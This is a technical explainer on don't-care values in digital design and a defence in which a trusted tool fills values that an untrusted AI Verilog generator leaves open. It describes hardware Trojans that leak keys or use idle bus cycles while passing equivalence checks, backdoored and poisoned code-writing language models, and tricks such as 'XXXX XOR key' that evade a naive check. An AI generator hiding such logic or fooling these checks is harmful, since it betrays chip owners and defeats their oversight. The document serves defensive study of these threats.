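# Letting a trusted synthesis tool, not an untrusted AI generator, fill in don't-care values

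## What is a don't-care value, and who normally chooses it?

A don't-care value is an output or next state of a digital circuit that the specification leaves open under some condition. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers on request must output the correct sum when a request arrives, but its specification may leave that output open the rest of the time. The finished chip's output wires still settle at 0 or 1 in every clock cycle, so a person or a program chooses each unspecified value before the chip is made.

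For decades, the choice of don't-care values mostly affected a design's size and speed, and occasionally caused a bug. The choice matters more when the design comes from an AI system that its owners do not fully trust, because a check against the requirements never tests a value that no requirement covers. One defence is to let the AI system (the generator) submit only a partial design, with some values explicitly left open, and have a trusted tool outside the generator's control choose every open value. Judging this defence requires knowing where open values come from and who fills them in now.

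### From specification to layout

Engineers turn a specification into a chip in stages, and each stage settles details that the previous one left open. The specification, usually prose with tables and diagrams, defines what the chip must do. Designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code in a language such as Verilog. This code defines the chip's registers, which are small memories that hold their values from one clock tick to the next, and how the logic between them computes each new value. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Place-and-route tools then turn the netlist into a layout, which specifies where every transistor and wire sits on the silicon.

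Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, lists the checks for each stage: simulation and formal proof for the RTL, an equivalence check for the netlist, and power and timing analysis for the layout. Fern also explains that gaps always remain at the top stage because a modern design holds several billion transistors, and nobody can write down what each should do in every cycle. Her example is a first-in first-out buffer, a queue in hardware. When the queue is empty, its read output could show the last value read, but a queue that has never held anything has no last value.

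### One open row

The table below describes a circuit with two inputs, i1 and i2. The specification fixes the output in three rows and leaves it open in the second.

| i1 | i2 | Required output | Open row filled with 0 | Open row filled with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | open | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit is an AND gate if the open row is set to 0, but if it is set to 1, the output equals i2 in every row and a plain wire can replace the gate. Designers leave rows open so that the synthesis tool can choose the value that needs less logic.

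The three fixed rows are the care part of the table. A completion is a fully specified version of the table that agrees with the care part. One open bit gives two completions, and *k* independent open bits give 2^*k*. Lee, Riener and De Micheli state the idea more generally in *External Don't Cares in Logic Synthesis* (2023). Let *R* be the set of all pairs (*b*, *y*) where the specification accepts output *y* for input pattern *b*. A complete function *f* is compatible with *R* if (*b*, *f*(*b*)) belongs to *R* for every input pattern *b*. This definition covers cases that marking single bits as open cannot express, such as two outputs that may be 00, 01 or 10 but never 11.

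### The two meanings of X

In Verilog, a designer marks a don't-care value with the letter X. A synthesis tool treats an assigned X as permission to use 0 or 1, separately for every bit and every input pattern it covers. Unfortunately, X also marks a value that a simulator cannot predict. Sutherland's *I'm Still In Love With My X!* lists eleven ways an X can arise in simulation, including deliberate assignment by a designer, registers that have not been reset, unconnected inputs, two drivers putting conflicting values on one wire, and blocks waking from a low-power mode.

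No current standard settles this. Lööw (2025), in *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog*, notes that the old Verilog synthesis standard has been withdrawn without a successor, and that engineers' knowledge of which code is synthesisable is a kind of folklore.

The damage comes from the mismatch between the two meanings. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003), a paper by a verification engineer at the chip designer Arm, explains how. A Verilog simulator handles X as a separate symbol, without taking into account that the value must be 0 or 1. Sometimes this makes the simulation too pessimistic. For example, "a AND NOT a" is 0 whatever a is, but the simulator reports X when a is X. It is worse when the simulator treats an unknown value as known. If the condition of an if statement is X, the simulator takes the else branch, as if the condition were 0, and never tries the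 other branch.

Turpin's example is the table above with its first row open as well, so the output, o1, has a fixed value only when i1 is 1. The two open bits allow four circuits: an AND gate, a wire from i2, a gate that outputs 1 when the inputs match, and "NOT i1, OR i2". A second piece of logic sets another output, o2, to 0 if o1 is 1 and to i2 otherwise. The test is only whether o2 can reach both 0 and 1.

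In RTL simulation, o2 can be 1, but only when i1 is 0 and i2 is 1. For that input, o1 is X, so the simulator takes the else branch and o2 copies the 1 from i2. In a real circuit that sets o1 to 1 for that input, o2 is always 0. Two of the four permitted circuits, the wire and "NOT i1, OR i2", have this fault. Synopsys's synthesis tool produced the wire, which is the smallest of the four.

The tool behaved correctly here, because the designer had declared the value unimportant, but other logic turned out to depend on it. Turpin's rule is to treat a don't-care as a "don't-know" until a proof shows that the condition can never occur.

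### External and internal don't-cares

Some don't-care values need no X because they follow from the circuit itself. *Boolean methods*, a set of lecture slides by De Micheli, gives an example with three AND gates. The first combines a and b, the second combines b and c, and the third combines their two results. When b is 0, the second gate outputs 0, so the final output is 0 whatever the first gate does. The first gate's output is therefore a don't-care when b is 0, and a tool may replace that gate with a wire from a.

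This is an observability don't-care, a value that has no observable effect under some condition. The other internal kind, the satisfiability don't-care, is an input pattern that cannot occur. For example, if one wire carries the AND of two signals and another carries their OR, the first is never 1 while the second is 0, so logic that reads both wires may produce any value for that pattern. A synthesis tool can work out both kinds from the netlist, and exploiting them does not change any of the circuit's outputs.

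External don't-cares come from outside the circuit. The specification may give no value, or the surrounding system may never send certain inputs or may ignore an output at certain times. In another of De Micheli's examples, a demultiplexer drives four inputs so that exactly one of them is 1 at any moment, and 12 of the 16 possible patterns never arrive. This can't be determined from the receiving circuit alone, so a person or a higher-level program has to supply the information, as Lee and colleagues note. In 2023 they knew of no open-source logic synthesis tool that could accept and use external don't-cares, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build the trusted tool from open-source parts.

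Only external don't-cares matter when dividing work between the generator and the trusted tool, because the value chosen for one determines how the chip behaves if the condition ever arises. Filling in an internal don't-care has no observable effect on the chip's outputs.

### State machines

Controllers contain many don't-care values. Engineers describe a controller as a finite state machine, which has a set of states, a reset state, a rule for the next state and a rule for the output. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022) treats such a machine as incompletely specified when some combination of state and input has a set of valid outputs instead of a single one. The next state can also have a set of valid choices.

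The state register can leave more values unspecified. An *n*-bit register can hold 2^*n* codes, but the RTL may name fewer states. *SecFSM* (2025), which describes a system for generating secure state machines with a language model, calls the leftover codes don't-care states. For example, a controller with five states needs a three-bit register, which has eight codes, so three are left over. With a single input bit, those three codes have six next-state entries of three bits each. These 18 bits can be filled in 262,144 ways, not counting the outputs. In normal operation the machine never enters the leftover codes, but an electrical fault can flip a register bit and put it in one. Its next step then depends entirely on how the next-state bits were filled in. This matters most near a protected state, which only listed states may enter because it grants access to something sensitive.

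*Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015) describes two principled ways to complete a machine, both from software testing. "Angelic" completion ignores an unexpected input and stays in the same state. "Chaotic" completion moves to an error state and never leaves it. A synthesis tool designed to minimize logic has no reason to use either. It also can't always find the smallest machine. Reducing a fully specified machine to the fewest states is quick, but for an incompletely specified one the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools therefore accept a machine that is small enough, and two tools may well produce different machines.

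### Why an equivalence check becomes a conformance check

After synthesis, an equivalence checker compares the netlist with the RTL. It matches the inputs, outputs and registers of the two designs, then checks whether the logic feeding each output and register gives the same result in both designs for every combination of 0s and 1s. If the RTL contains no X, a pass means the two designs compute the same thing.

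An X in the RTL weakens what equivalence checking proves. In the usual mode, which Turpin calls 2-state consistency, the netlist may have either bit wherever the reference has an X. Equivalence checking then becomes what Fern calls "conformance checking", in which the netlist only has to match one of the many circuits that the RTL permits. In the terms used earlier, the checker proves that the netlist is compatible with *R*. For the table with one open row, both the AND gate and the wire pass, although they are not equivalent to each other. The faulty wire in Turpin's example also passes. An untrusted designer can exploit this, because a malicious completion conforms as well as an innocent one.

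Checkers also have a stricter mode, 2-state equality, which tries both values for every X in the reference as well. This mode catches the difference in Turpin's example, but it also raises false alarms. The checker examines the logic between registers without working out which register contents can occur, so it flags X's that a running chip would never reach. Turpin recommends starting with the strict mode and accepting a pass in the looser one only with a proof that the flagged X's are unreachable.

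Correctly checking that each block conforms to its specification does not guarantee that the whole chip is correct. Engineers expect to be able to replace a block's specification with any correct implementation of it. In *Be careful with don't cares*, Brand, Bergamaschi and Stok (1995) showed that this can fail when don't-cares are involved, depending on exactly what "don't care" means. In *Don't cares in synthesis* (1998), they found that no method for the design languages of the time could combine unrestricted use of X, implementation of a large design one part at a time, and assurance that the final result is correct.

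### Who chooses today

The RTL designer often chooses the don't-care value. The specification gives no value, but the code has to assign one, so the designer writes a 0. The value is then fixed, and the equivalence checker enforces that 0 as strictly as if the specification had required it.

Some projects now require this. An earlier version of lowRISC's *Verilog Coding Style Guide*, written for a family of open-source chip designs, told designers to mark don't-cares with X wherever that was safe, to help the tool optimise. The current text in lowRISC's *style guides* instead says that RTL must never use X to signal a don't-care to synthesis, and that designers should define every value, even for illegal or unreachable inputs. It quotes a short form of the rule, "for security-critical designs, there are no don't-cares", and questions whether the gates saved were worth the trouble.

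If an X remains in the RTL, the synthesis tool chooses its value. Turpin says the tool resolves every X while it simplifies the Boolean expressions, before it considers which physical gates are available. Fišer and Schmidt warn that a simplifier run at that point can bias the final circuit by giving the don't-cares particular values too soon. The choice can also change even if the code doesn't. Turpin describes bugs that stay hidden until a new version of the synthesis tool simplifies the logic differently.

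Sometimes nobody knowingly chooses the value. Sutherland describes a program counter, the register that tracks a processor's next instruction, whose "load" input is left unconnected because the design never uses it. In simulation, the unknown value makes the if statement that checks the input take its else branch, and the counter counts correctly. In silicon, the transistors and the capacitance of the wiring determine whether the floating input reads as 0 or 1. If it reads as 0, the counter loads garbage on every clock tick.

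AI-written Verilog seems to be becoming the most common case of this kind, judging by how much recent work addresses gaps in specifications. *VClare* (2026) studies specifications that omit edge cases such as overflow, reset and invalid input. When it introduced these defects, along with others such as contradictions, into sound specifications, the generated code passed fewer tests. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) found that some benchmark task descriptions omit a register's initial value, so a model can write correct logic and still fail. *SpecLens* (2026) compares several AI-written candidates for one specification, looks for places where their behaviour differs, and derives constraints that settle the ambiguity. *VeriLadder* (2026) starts from finished Verilog and has a language model describe each output, including any behaviour that the code leaves undefined.

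That last method can find only the gaps that are still visible in the code. A language model that has to deliver complete Verilog fills every gap with some value, and nothing in the resulting RTL distinguishes those values from the ones the specification required.

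## What can an untrusted designer hide in values left open?

A hardware Trojan is malicious behaviour deliberately built into a circuit. Most published Trojans break the specification, but only rarely. For example, a Trojan may corrupt a calculation only when one particular number appears on a bus. Others leak information through power consumption or timing without changing any logic value. Fern's dissertation studies Trojans that change only the values the specification leaves open. These Trojans never break the specification, so they don't need a rare trigger to stay hidden.

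A dishonest engineer, a supplier of ready-made blocks or a design tool could insert such a Trojan, and so could an AI generator that writes the RTL.

### A key in an open row

Fern's smallest example is a module with a four-bit data input, a four-bit secret key and a two-bit control input. The specification covers three of the four control settings. XOR compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ.

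| Control | Required output | Output with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | data | data |
| 01 | data XOR key | data XOR key |
| 10 | data with every bit inverted | data with every bit inverted |
| 11 | open | key |

The four X's that the RTL assigns in the last row leave 1,024 bits open, because data and key together have 256 combinations and each leaves four output bits open. The row therefore has 2^1024 possible completions. One always outputs 0000, and another outputs the key. Open values are useful to an attacker because they can be filled in to copy another signal, as the second completion does.

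Fern used a commercial equivalence checker, Cadence's Conformal LEC, to compare this module's original RTL with RTL that contained the Trojan, and then with a netlist that contained it. The checker reported no difference in either comparison, because both versions agree with the care part.

She calls the example contrived, and the leak is weak in one respect, because the Trojan is only useful to an observer who doesn't know the data. Anyone who knows the data can already recover the key under setting 01 by XORing the output with the data. The example is still a valid demonstration of what the checker accepts.

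### When an open value is dangerous

An open value is dangerous if the chip can reach the situation where the value applies and an observer can see the effect of the choice. Many don't-care values fail one of these conditions.

Fern illustrates this by adding a counter to the module. The counter runs from 0 to 4 in a three-bit register, and the new RTL has six don't-care bits. Four of them apply only when the counter holds 5, 6 or 7, which never happens. The other two apply when it holds 4, but an AND gate blocks one of them from the output, so only one of the six bits can carry information.

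A don't-care bit is dangerous exactly when some input sequence makes an observable signal differ between two copies of the circuit, one with the bit set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. The more input sequences do this, the more occasions an observer has to learn the bit's value, so Fern suggests ranking the bits by the number of such sequences if a designer can't fix them all.

What an untrusted designer can hide depends on what an observer can see. An observer may see only the chip's output pins, or may run a program on the chip and read some of its registers. *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes Trojans that use internal don't-cares to stay hidden and pass formal equivalence checking, although these don't-cares look harmless if judged only by what an observer can see.

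### A processor that still gets the right answer

Fern's larger example is a publicly available processor for elliptic-curve cryptography, with over 300,000 gates. It takes a point on a curve and a secret number, the key, and adds the point to itself that many times. The resulting point can be public because finding the key from it is extremely hard. The calculation takes many clock cycles, and a "done" signal shows when the two output coordinates hold the answer.

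The RTL contains 538 don't-care bits, many of them in control signals that the designer considered irrelevant at a particular step. Fern inspected the code and found two bits that leave the contents of certain registers unknown during one intermediate step. One of those registers feeds an output coordinate. Her Trojan puts the key on that output during that step, and the final answer remains correct.

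Fern assumes an observer who can read the processor's ordinary outputs but not its inputs, registers or internal wires. The observer only has to read those outputs before the done signal arrives. Engineers don't normally treat an unknown output in the middle of a calculation as a bug, so nobody would have objected to the two X's. Fern's automated analysis later identified the same two bits, along with 33 others that it classed as definitely dangerous.

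The Trojan seems to depend on interpreting X broadly. The two open bits control whether a group of registers stores a value and which address it uses. Leaving them open makes the output X in simulation, and Fern treats that X as freedom to output anything, including the key. A tool that could choose only the two control bits would have less freedom, since it could affect only which stored or newly computed value appeared. But if its choice depended on the key, it could still reveal something about the key.

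### Data on an idle bus

Many open values never appear as an X in code. A chip's processors, memories and peripherals communicate over an on-chip bus, a set of connections with a protocol for using them. In AXI4, a widely used protocol from Arm, a "valid" signal is high when the data lines carry a transfer. When the signal is low, the protocol does not specify the values on those lines, and non-malicious components ignore them.

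*Hardware Trojans in Incompletely Specified On-chip Bus Systems*, by Fern, San and colleagues, describes a general model for a hidden communication channel on such a bus. The channel sends data only in cycles when the lines are otherwise idle, so it never delays or alters a real transfer. The model applies to any bus protocol, because every protocol has to distinguish a transfer from an idle cycle.

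In her dissertation, Fern tested the channel in a simulated system with three processors and two small adder circuits. The channel gave each adder access to data that a processor was reading from the other adder, which the original bus did not allow. More than 50 automatic checks for protocol violations, supplied by Arm, ran throughout, and none detected a problem. The channel increased the amount of logic in the design by at most 3%.

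She then built a complete system on a programmable chip with two Arm processor cores and a multi-user version of Linux. The administrator (root) copied data between two memory locations that an ordinary user could not read. Trojans in the bus and a memory controller saved a second copy in a memory that every user could read, and an ordinary user retrieved it. The Trojans added about 1% to the logic in the programmable part of the chip and did not slow its clock.

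This attack needs more than the one on the cryptographic processor. Something has to put the secret on the bus, a second compromised component has to receive it, and the attacker needs an account on the machine. Fern notes that a compromised network controller could send the data out instead, and then the attacker wouldn't need an account.

The receiving end was also easier to find than the channel itself because it wrote the stolen data into ordinary memory locations. A test could have stored a value there, waited for a transfer and found that the value had changed. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) describes a version in which the receiver avoids this weakness by keeping four stolen bits in an unused part of a register.

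### Why exhaustive testing does not help

A test compares a circuit's outputs with expected values, but an open value has no expected value. Engineers who tried every possible input sequence would find a Trojan that waits for a rare number, which would cause a wrong answer when the number arrived. They would still miss the key in Fern's open row, because the specification permits any answer there. A perfect equivalence checker would miss it for the same reason.

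Some detection tools look for logic that rarely becomes active. This works against Trojans with rare triggers, but a Trojan that uses idle bus cycles may be active much of the time, because those cycles are common.

Fern also measured how much an ordinary test suite overlooks. She inserted 1,183 small artificial errors, one at a time, into a serial-port controller and ran a set of 80 tests from a commercial supplier. The tests missed 110 of the errors. Thirty of those changed signals that an observer could see, but did not affect the suite's own measure of which functions it had exercised. The three errors she ranked most dangerous all made the controller update its bus output when nothing was reading it.

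She built a Trojan that used this gap to output other data during every write. She then added a rule to the tests that the output may change only after a reset or in response to a read. With that rule, the suite detected the three errors and the Trojan. The rule helped because it specified a value that had been left open, but someone had to notice the gap before writing the rule.

The method in the 2017 work by Fern and colleagues does not require anyone to specify the missing values. An engineer lists pairs (*x*, *C*), where *x* is a signal and *C* is a condition under which its value should not matter. If *f*(*x*) is an output of the circuit, a solver looks for any input that satisfies

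*C* AND (*f*(*x*₀) XOR *f*(*x*₁))

for two values *x*₀ and *x*₁. A solution means that a supposedly irrelevant signal affects an output. The method found the Trojans in an adder and a serial-port controller and raised no false alarms on clean versions of either. It can only examine pairs on the list, however, and Fern and colleagues say that identifying them is "still far from complete".

In *The undetectable and unprovable hardware trojan horse* (2013), Wei and Potkonjak developed a way to embed a Trojan automatically in any finite state machine. The Trojan needs no additional gates because it merges with the specified design. They write that even after it causes provable damage, nobody can prove that the design contains malicious circuitry.

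An honest synthesis tool produced Turpin's faulty wire, so a harmful value is not evidence of bad intent. This may be one reason why proof is so difficult. Wei and Potkonjak concluded that effort should move from detecting Trojans to synthesis for trusted systems. Having a trusted tool choose the don't-care values applies that advice to one part of the design.

### Backdoored AI generators

People designed all the Trojans described so far. Research on malicious AI generators has concentrated on backdoors, in which an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data. The trained model then writes normal RTL unless a prompt contains a certain word or pattern, in which case it adds something malicious.

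In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in models that write hardware code. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, on data in which 4–5% of the examples were poisoned. When triggered, the model wrote, for example, a memory that returned a wrong value at one address and a queue that dropped one particular number. VerilogEval, a standard benchmark for AI-written Verilog, gave little sign of the backdoor: in the two cases where they reported the comparison, the backdoored model's scores were 95% and 97% of the clean model's.

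These changes all affect specified behaviour. In another case, the model wrote a slower adder that still computed every sum correctly. The survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) cites this as an example of what functional checks miss. The slower adder isn't a don't-care Trojan either, because it changes the circuit's speed but not its outputs.

The closest case is in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where malicious code adds a register that copies the module's input. No specified output depends on the register, so the module passes every test, but the register's activity could leak information through a side channel such as power consumption. Like Fern's Trojans, this code stays outside what the specification covers, but it adds an extra part rather than filling in a value that the specification left open.

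Yang and colleagues also propose a defence that extracts the functional requirements from a prompt, such as the width of a counter, and compares the model's output from those alone with its output from the full prompt. Where the two differ sharply, it favours the version based on the requirements. Across three attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2%. The defence relies on the attacker hiding the trigger in wording that does not affect the circuit's function, such as a request for clean code.

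Other defences try to repair the model or its training data. *SafeTune* (2026) filters out poisoned examples before training. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) retrains part of a model that may already be poisoned, using a smaller, trusted model as a guide. Before repair, the four poisoned models it tested produced malicious code for 68–94% of trigger prompts. The best repair in the main comparison lowered this only to 16–18%, though a variant tested on one model reached 9%. Another language model classified the outputs as malicious or not, and its labels matched manual inspection more than 90% of the time.

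The poisoned models in this experiment were also much worse at ordinary work. One model's VerilogEval score fell from 57% to 29%, so an owner who had the original would probably have noticed the drop. This makes them less realistic as hidden threats than the models in *RTL-Breaker*.

None of these experiments hid anything in a don't-care value, and none studied a model that inserts Trojans without having been poisoned by an outsider. The reason seems to be that the researchers set out to test other things. Mankali and colleagues say their poisoning method does not depend on what the malicious code does, and training examples with a secret hidden in a don't-care value would look much like the ones they used.

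They also expect attackers to respond with rarer triggers, because chip designers usually compare new code with a reference model. Rare triggers would defeat a test suite, but a formal equivalence check covers every input. If the reference is sound, an attacker who faces such a check has to leave the specified outputs alone and use what remains, including every value the reference leaves open.

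## How is the work divided between generator and trusted tool?

The defence takes the open values away from the generator in five steps:

1. People who do not rely on the generator write the specification. It includes a list of open values as pairs, each giving a signal and the condition under which its value is open.
2. The generator submits a partial design, with an X wherever the list leaves a value open.
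3. A checker replaces every X with a free input, an extra input that can be 0 or 1 in any clock cycle. It then proves that the care part is correct whatever the free inputs do.
4. The trusted tool replaces every X with a value, following its filling rule.
5. The checker examines the filled design. It proves again that the care part is correct, and also that each listed signal has the tool's chosen value whenever its condition holds.

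The pairs have the same form as the ones Fern and colleagues used to detect Trojans. Four entries for circuits described earlier might look like this:

| Circuit | Signal | Open when |
|---|---|---|
| Module with a secret key | output | control is 11 |
| Queue | read output | no read request arrives, or the queue is empty |
| AXI4 bus | write data | the valid signal is low |
| Serial-port controller | data output to the bus | the controller is not answering a read |

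In step 3, the checker proves that the circuit meets its specification for every possible filling. Let *s* stand for the circuit's inputs and register contents, *d* for the free inputs, *F*(*s*, *d*) for the resulting outputs, and *R*, as before, for the set of pairs that the specification accepts. The checker proves that (*s*, *F*(*s*, *d*)) belongs to *R* for every *s* and every *d*. This covers any rule that computes *d* from *s*, so the owner can change the filling rule later without repeating the proof. If the generator leaves a required value open, the proof fails because some choice of *d* gives a wrong answer.

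Open-source software already does much of this. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* documents an equivalence checker, built on the synthesis tool Yosys, that treats X differently in the two designs it compares. An X output in the reference matches any value, while an X in the design under test becomes an arbitrary value. The specification therefore has to be the reference. If someone swapped the two, a generator could pass the check by submitting a design whose outputs were all X.

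YosysHQ's *setundef* describes a single Yosys command that can fill in the don't-care values, written as X. The command can replace every X with 0, 1 or random bits from a chosen seed. It can also insert free values for the proof, either constant or changing over time. The proof needs values that can change over time, because a constant would not cover a filling that depends on the data.

The owner has to trust the list, the checker and the filling program. Basu, Saeed and colleagues (2019) examined how chip-design software, from high-level synthesis through to verification and testing, could be used to introduce vulnerabilities. A program that only replaces X's with constants is far easier to inspect than a commercial synthesis tool, which is a good reason to keep filling separate from synthesis.

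No X remains after step 5, so an equivalence checker can compare the netlist against the filled RTL. Fern also proposes replacing dangerous X's with fixed values to get a stronger reference, but her method starts from Trojan-free RTL. An owner whose RTL comes from an untrusted generator lacks that starting point and needs the independent specification instead. No known published system carries out all five steps.

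### When the generator fixes an open value

The rest of the procedure depends on the list in step 1. Without it, the generator would decide what counted as open. In Fern's module with the secret key, it could write the key in the open row instead of four X's. Step 3 would pass, because the specification accepts any value there, and there would be nothing left for the trusted tool to fill in.

With an independent list, the owner can reject a design that fixes a listed value, rewrite the value to X, or override the signal with trusted logic.

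The test for rejection must do more than check that each listed bit can still be both 0 and 1 once the X's have become free inputs. A dishonest generator can pass that check by writing "XXXX XOR key" in the open row. Whatever the key is, some choice of the four X's produces each possible output, so the row appears to be open. But if the trusted tool fills the X's with 0000, the output is the key. If it fills them with 0110, the output is the key XOR 0110, and anyone who knows the filling can recover the key.

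A stricter test reserves one free input *d* for each listed bit *x* and requires the design to pass it through unchanged. If *C* is the condition in the pair, a solver looks for any situation that satisfies

*C* AND (*x* XOR *d*)

and the checker rejects the design if there is one. The XOR trick fails this test because *x* differs from *d* whenever the key bit is 1. The second proof in step 5 would catch it too. Rejection would also stop many honest designs, since a language model asked for Verilog normally writes complete Verilog. The generator would need an error message and another attempt.

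Rewriting avoids the extra attempts. A trusted program finds the listed value in the code and replaces it with X, which is easy when the open row has its own line. It's harder when one expression covers several rows. For example, a designer could implement Fern's module by inverting the data if the first control bit is 1, then XORing the result with the key if the second control bit is 1. This gives the required output in all three specified rows. Under the open setting, 11, it outputs the inverted data XOR the key, although no line of code mentions that setting.

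To rewrite this design, the program has to wrap the whole expression in a condition that outputs X when the control is 11 and the original expression otherwise. Something must still replace the X, and a synthesis tool that minimizes circuit size might well restore the original expression.

An override adds trusted logic at the module's boundary, between the generated circuit and the output:

output = fill value if *C* holds, otherwise the generated value

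For a single bit, this is (*C* AND fill) OR ((NOT *C*) AND generated). If the fill value is 0, it simplifies to (NOT *C*) AND generated. Even if the generator submits a complete design, whatever it wrote for the open case never reaches the output, so nobody has to find or analyse it.

Fern considers an override for on-chip buses that would hold every other signal on a channel at 0 while the valid signal is low. Address and data lines are typically 32 or 64 bits wide, so hundreds of bits would need the extra logic. She cites an earlier secure bus design that blanked the data lines of components not involved in a transfer, which significantly reduced the bus's maximum speed. Her lower-overhead option is to override only the control signals that a Trojan could use to mark which idle cycles carry stolen data. The data lines could still carry that data, but a receiver would find it much harder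 to tell which cycles contain it.

### Where the condition comes from

An override works only if *C* is correct, so trusted signals have to determine it. The queue's read output, for example, is open when no read request arrives or when the queue is empty. The request comes from outside the module, but the generator's own code computes whether the queue is empty. If the result is wrongly "not empty" in some cycle, the override switches off and the generated value reaches the output.

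Trusted logic can keep its own count instead, adding one for each accepted write and subtracting one for each accepted read. For a queue with eight places, this takes a four-bit counter. The alternative is to treat the generator's "empty" signal as part of the specification and prove in step 3 that it is always right.

The same choice arises in Fern's cryptographic processor. An override that holds both output coordinates at 0 until the done signal is high would block her Trojan. The generator's code produces the done signal, but the specification requires the coordinates to be correct whenever that signal is high. If the generator raised the signal early to expose the key, it would violate the specification, and a proof covering the whole calculation would detect this.

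*C* also has to refer to the right clock cycle. In the module with the secret key, a register delays the output by one clock tick, so the override needs an extra one-bit register to store whether the control was 11 at the previous tick. The override protects only the signals it covers, so if an observer can run a program that reads some of the chip's internal registers, the boundary has to include those registers.

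### Open values that have no X

Searching the code for X's would miss many open values. Fern's queue contains a line that copies the next item to the read output if a read request arrives and the queue is not empty. No line covers the opposite case, so the output keeps its old value. The code is complete and contains no X, even though the specification leaves the output's value between reads open.

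The Trojan in this queue is a selector that puts a secret on the read output whenever no valid read is happening. The pair in the list exposes the don't-care value, whether or not the code marks it as one.

Some gaps cannot be written as a pair. *RTL-BenchMT* describes benchmark tasks that don't specify what triggers a block of registers to update. This omission can affect the registers' contents in any cycle, so someone has to complete the specification before anyone can list what is still unspecified.

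### Finding the gaps

Mutation testing, the method used in Fern's experiment with 1,183 artificial errors, is one way to find unlisted open values. In the queue, an engineer could change the condition for a read from "requested AND not empty" to "requested OR not empty", so that the read output changes when nobody is reading. If every test still passes, the engineer can compare the signals from the two versions to find a value that no test covers, without knowing what the correct value would have been.

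Mutation testing normally requires a lot of manual inspection, because many undetected errors are harmless. Fern reduced this work by recording whether each error changed any of the serial-port controller's 38 observable bits, and whether it changed the test suite's record of which functions the tests had exercised. Of the 110 errors that the tests missed, 78 changed neither, which left 32 to inspect. She ranked errors by how many observable bits they changed, for how long, and in how many tests.

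After the gap on the bus was fixed, the highest-ranked error was in the interrupt signal, which tells the processor that the controller needs attention. The error made this signal unknown for many cycles in 49 of the 80 tests, and the test suite did not detect it. The specification covered the interrupt but the tests checked it badly, so adding it to the list of open values would have been a mistake. Someone therefore has to examine each result before it becomes a pair.

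The suite has to run again for every artificial error until a test detects it, and engineers have no reliable way to know when they have tried enough errors. In *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*, Fern and Cheng start from the assertions that most industrial projects already have. An assertion is a statement that must hold whenever the design runs, such as "a full queue never accepts a write". They combine the assertions with simulation records to identify behaviour that no assertion covers, then use existing Trojan detection methods to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. They found missing functionality in a queue this way. They also detected Trojans in a system with an AXI4-Lite bus, a simpler relative of AXI4, by analysing Arm's assertions for that protocol.

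Assertions can also come from an existing design. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (2026) describes a tool that generates assertions as a "snapshot" of a module, so that engineers can see whether a later AI-written version behaves differently. A formal verification tool measures how much of the module's behaviour the snapshot covers. High coverage would leave fewer gaps, but the original module has to be trustworthy, because if the generator wrote it, the snapshot would turn the generator's choices into requirements.

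A similar problem affects systems that improve the specification as they go. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes a framework that resolves ambiguities before any code is written, which would help produce a better list. The framework then uses failed proofs to refine the code, the specification and the formal properties together. An owner who doesn't trust the generator would have to keep the generator out of this refinement step, because a revised specification could drop a pair from the list.

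### Sketches with holes

Programmers have used partial designs for a different purpose since at least the 2000s. In a sketch, the programmer writes the structure of a program and leaves holes for the tedious details. In *Sketching with Partial Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues give the example of finding the rightmost 0 in a binary number, so that 10100111 gives 00001000. The programmer writes a slow but obvious version as the specification, and a sketch of a faster one: NOT (*x* + hole) AND (*x* + hole). A solver fills the holes with 0 and 1, which makes the two versions agree for every *x*.

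*VeriSketch* (Ardeshiricham, Takashima and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to hardware with security requirements. A designer submits Verilog with holes and a list of properties, including restrictions on where secret information may flow. One solver query proposes values for the holes, and another searches for an input that violates a property. Each such input adds a constraint on the next proposal. The process ends when the second query finds no violation or the first finds no values that satisfy the constraints.

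Ardeshiricham and colleagues used it on the control logic of a cache, a small fast memory that several programs share. An existing secure design let a program lock its sensitive data in the cache. When they tried to verify their own Verilog version, they found that using locked data still updated the record of which data had been used least recently. An attacker could detect this by timing memory accesses. In one of their sketches, they kept the ordinary structure of the cache and left two control signals open. One of these signals depends on five inputs, so its truth table has 32 open entries and more than four billion possible functions. The solver filled in both signals so that the cache provably did not have this leak.

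Filling a sketch follows different logic from the trusted tool's filling step, though the two look similar. The values in a sketch's holes determine whether the design is correct, and *some* filling *p* must work for every input *x*. Ardeshiricham and colleagues write this as ∃*p* ∀*x* φ(*x*, *p*), where φ stands for the design and its requirements. Step 3 of the defence requires *every* filling to work, since a don't-care value must make no difference to the care part.

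Sketches are a poor format for an untrusted generator because, if only one value fits a hole, whoever wrote the sketch has effectively chosen that value. *Sketching with Partial Programs* assumes an honest programmer, so this doesn't matter there. In *FPGA Technology Mapping Using Sketch-Guided Program Synthesis* (2024), which is about fitting designs onto reprogrammable chips, each hole has a finite set of permitted contents, and synthesis fails if none of them works. An untrusted author could supply a set in which every working option was harmful. The security properties in *VeriSketch* would help if someone other than the untrusted author wrote them.

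In synthesis from temporal specifications, the tool also chooses the structure. The designer writes only rules about events over time, such as "every request receives an answer within three cycles", and the tool builds a state machine that follows them. An untrusted generator would have no design to submit, but the method becomes very slow as specifications grow.

### Tables and formulas

Tables are a simpler format for a partial design. *Mitigating hallucinations and omissions in LLMs for invertible problems* (2025) describes tables in which each row gives input conditions and the resulting outputs, with X marking don't-care values. In that paper, people write the tables and a language model turns them into hardware code. The defence would instead have the model write the tables, because an ordinary program can translate them and fill the open entries by a fixed rule.

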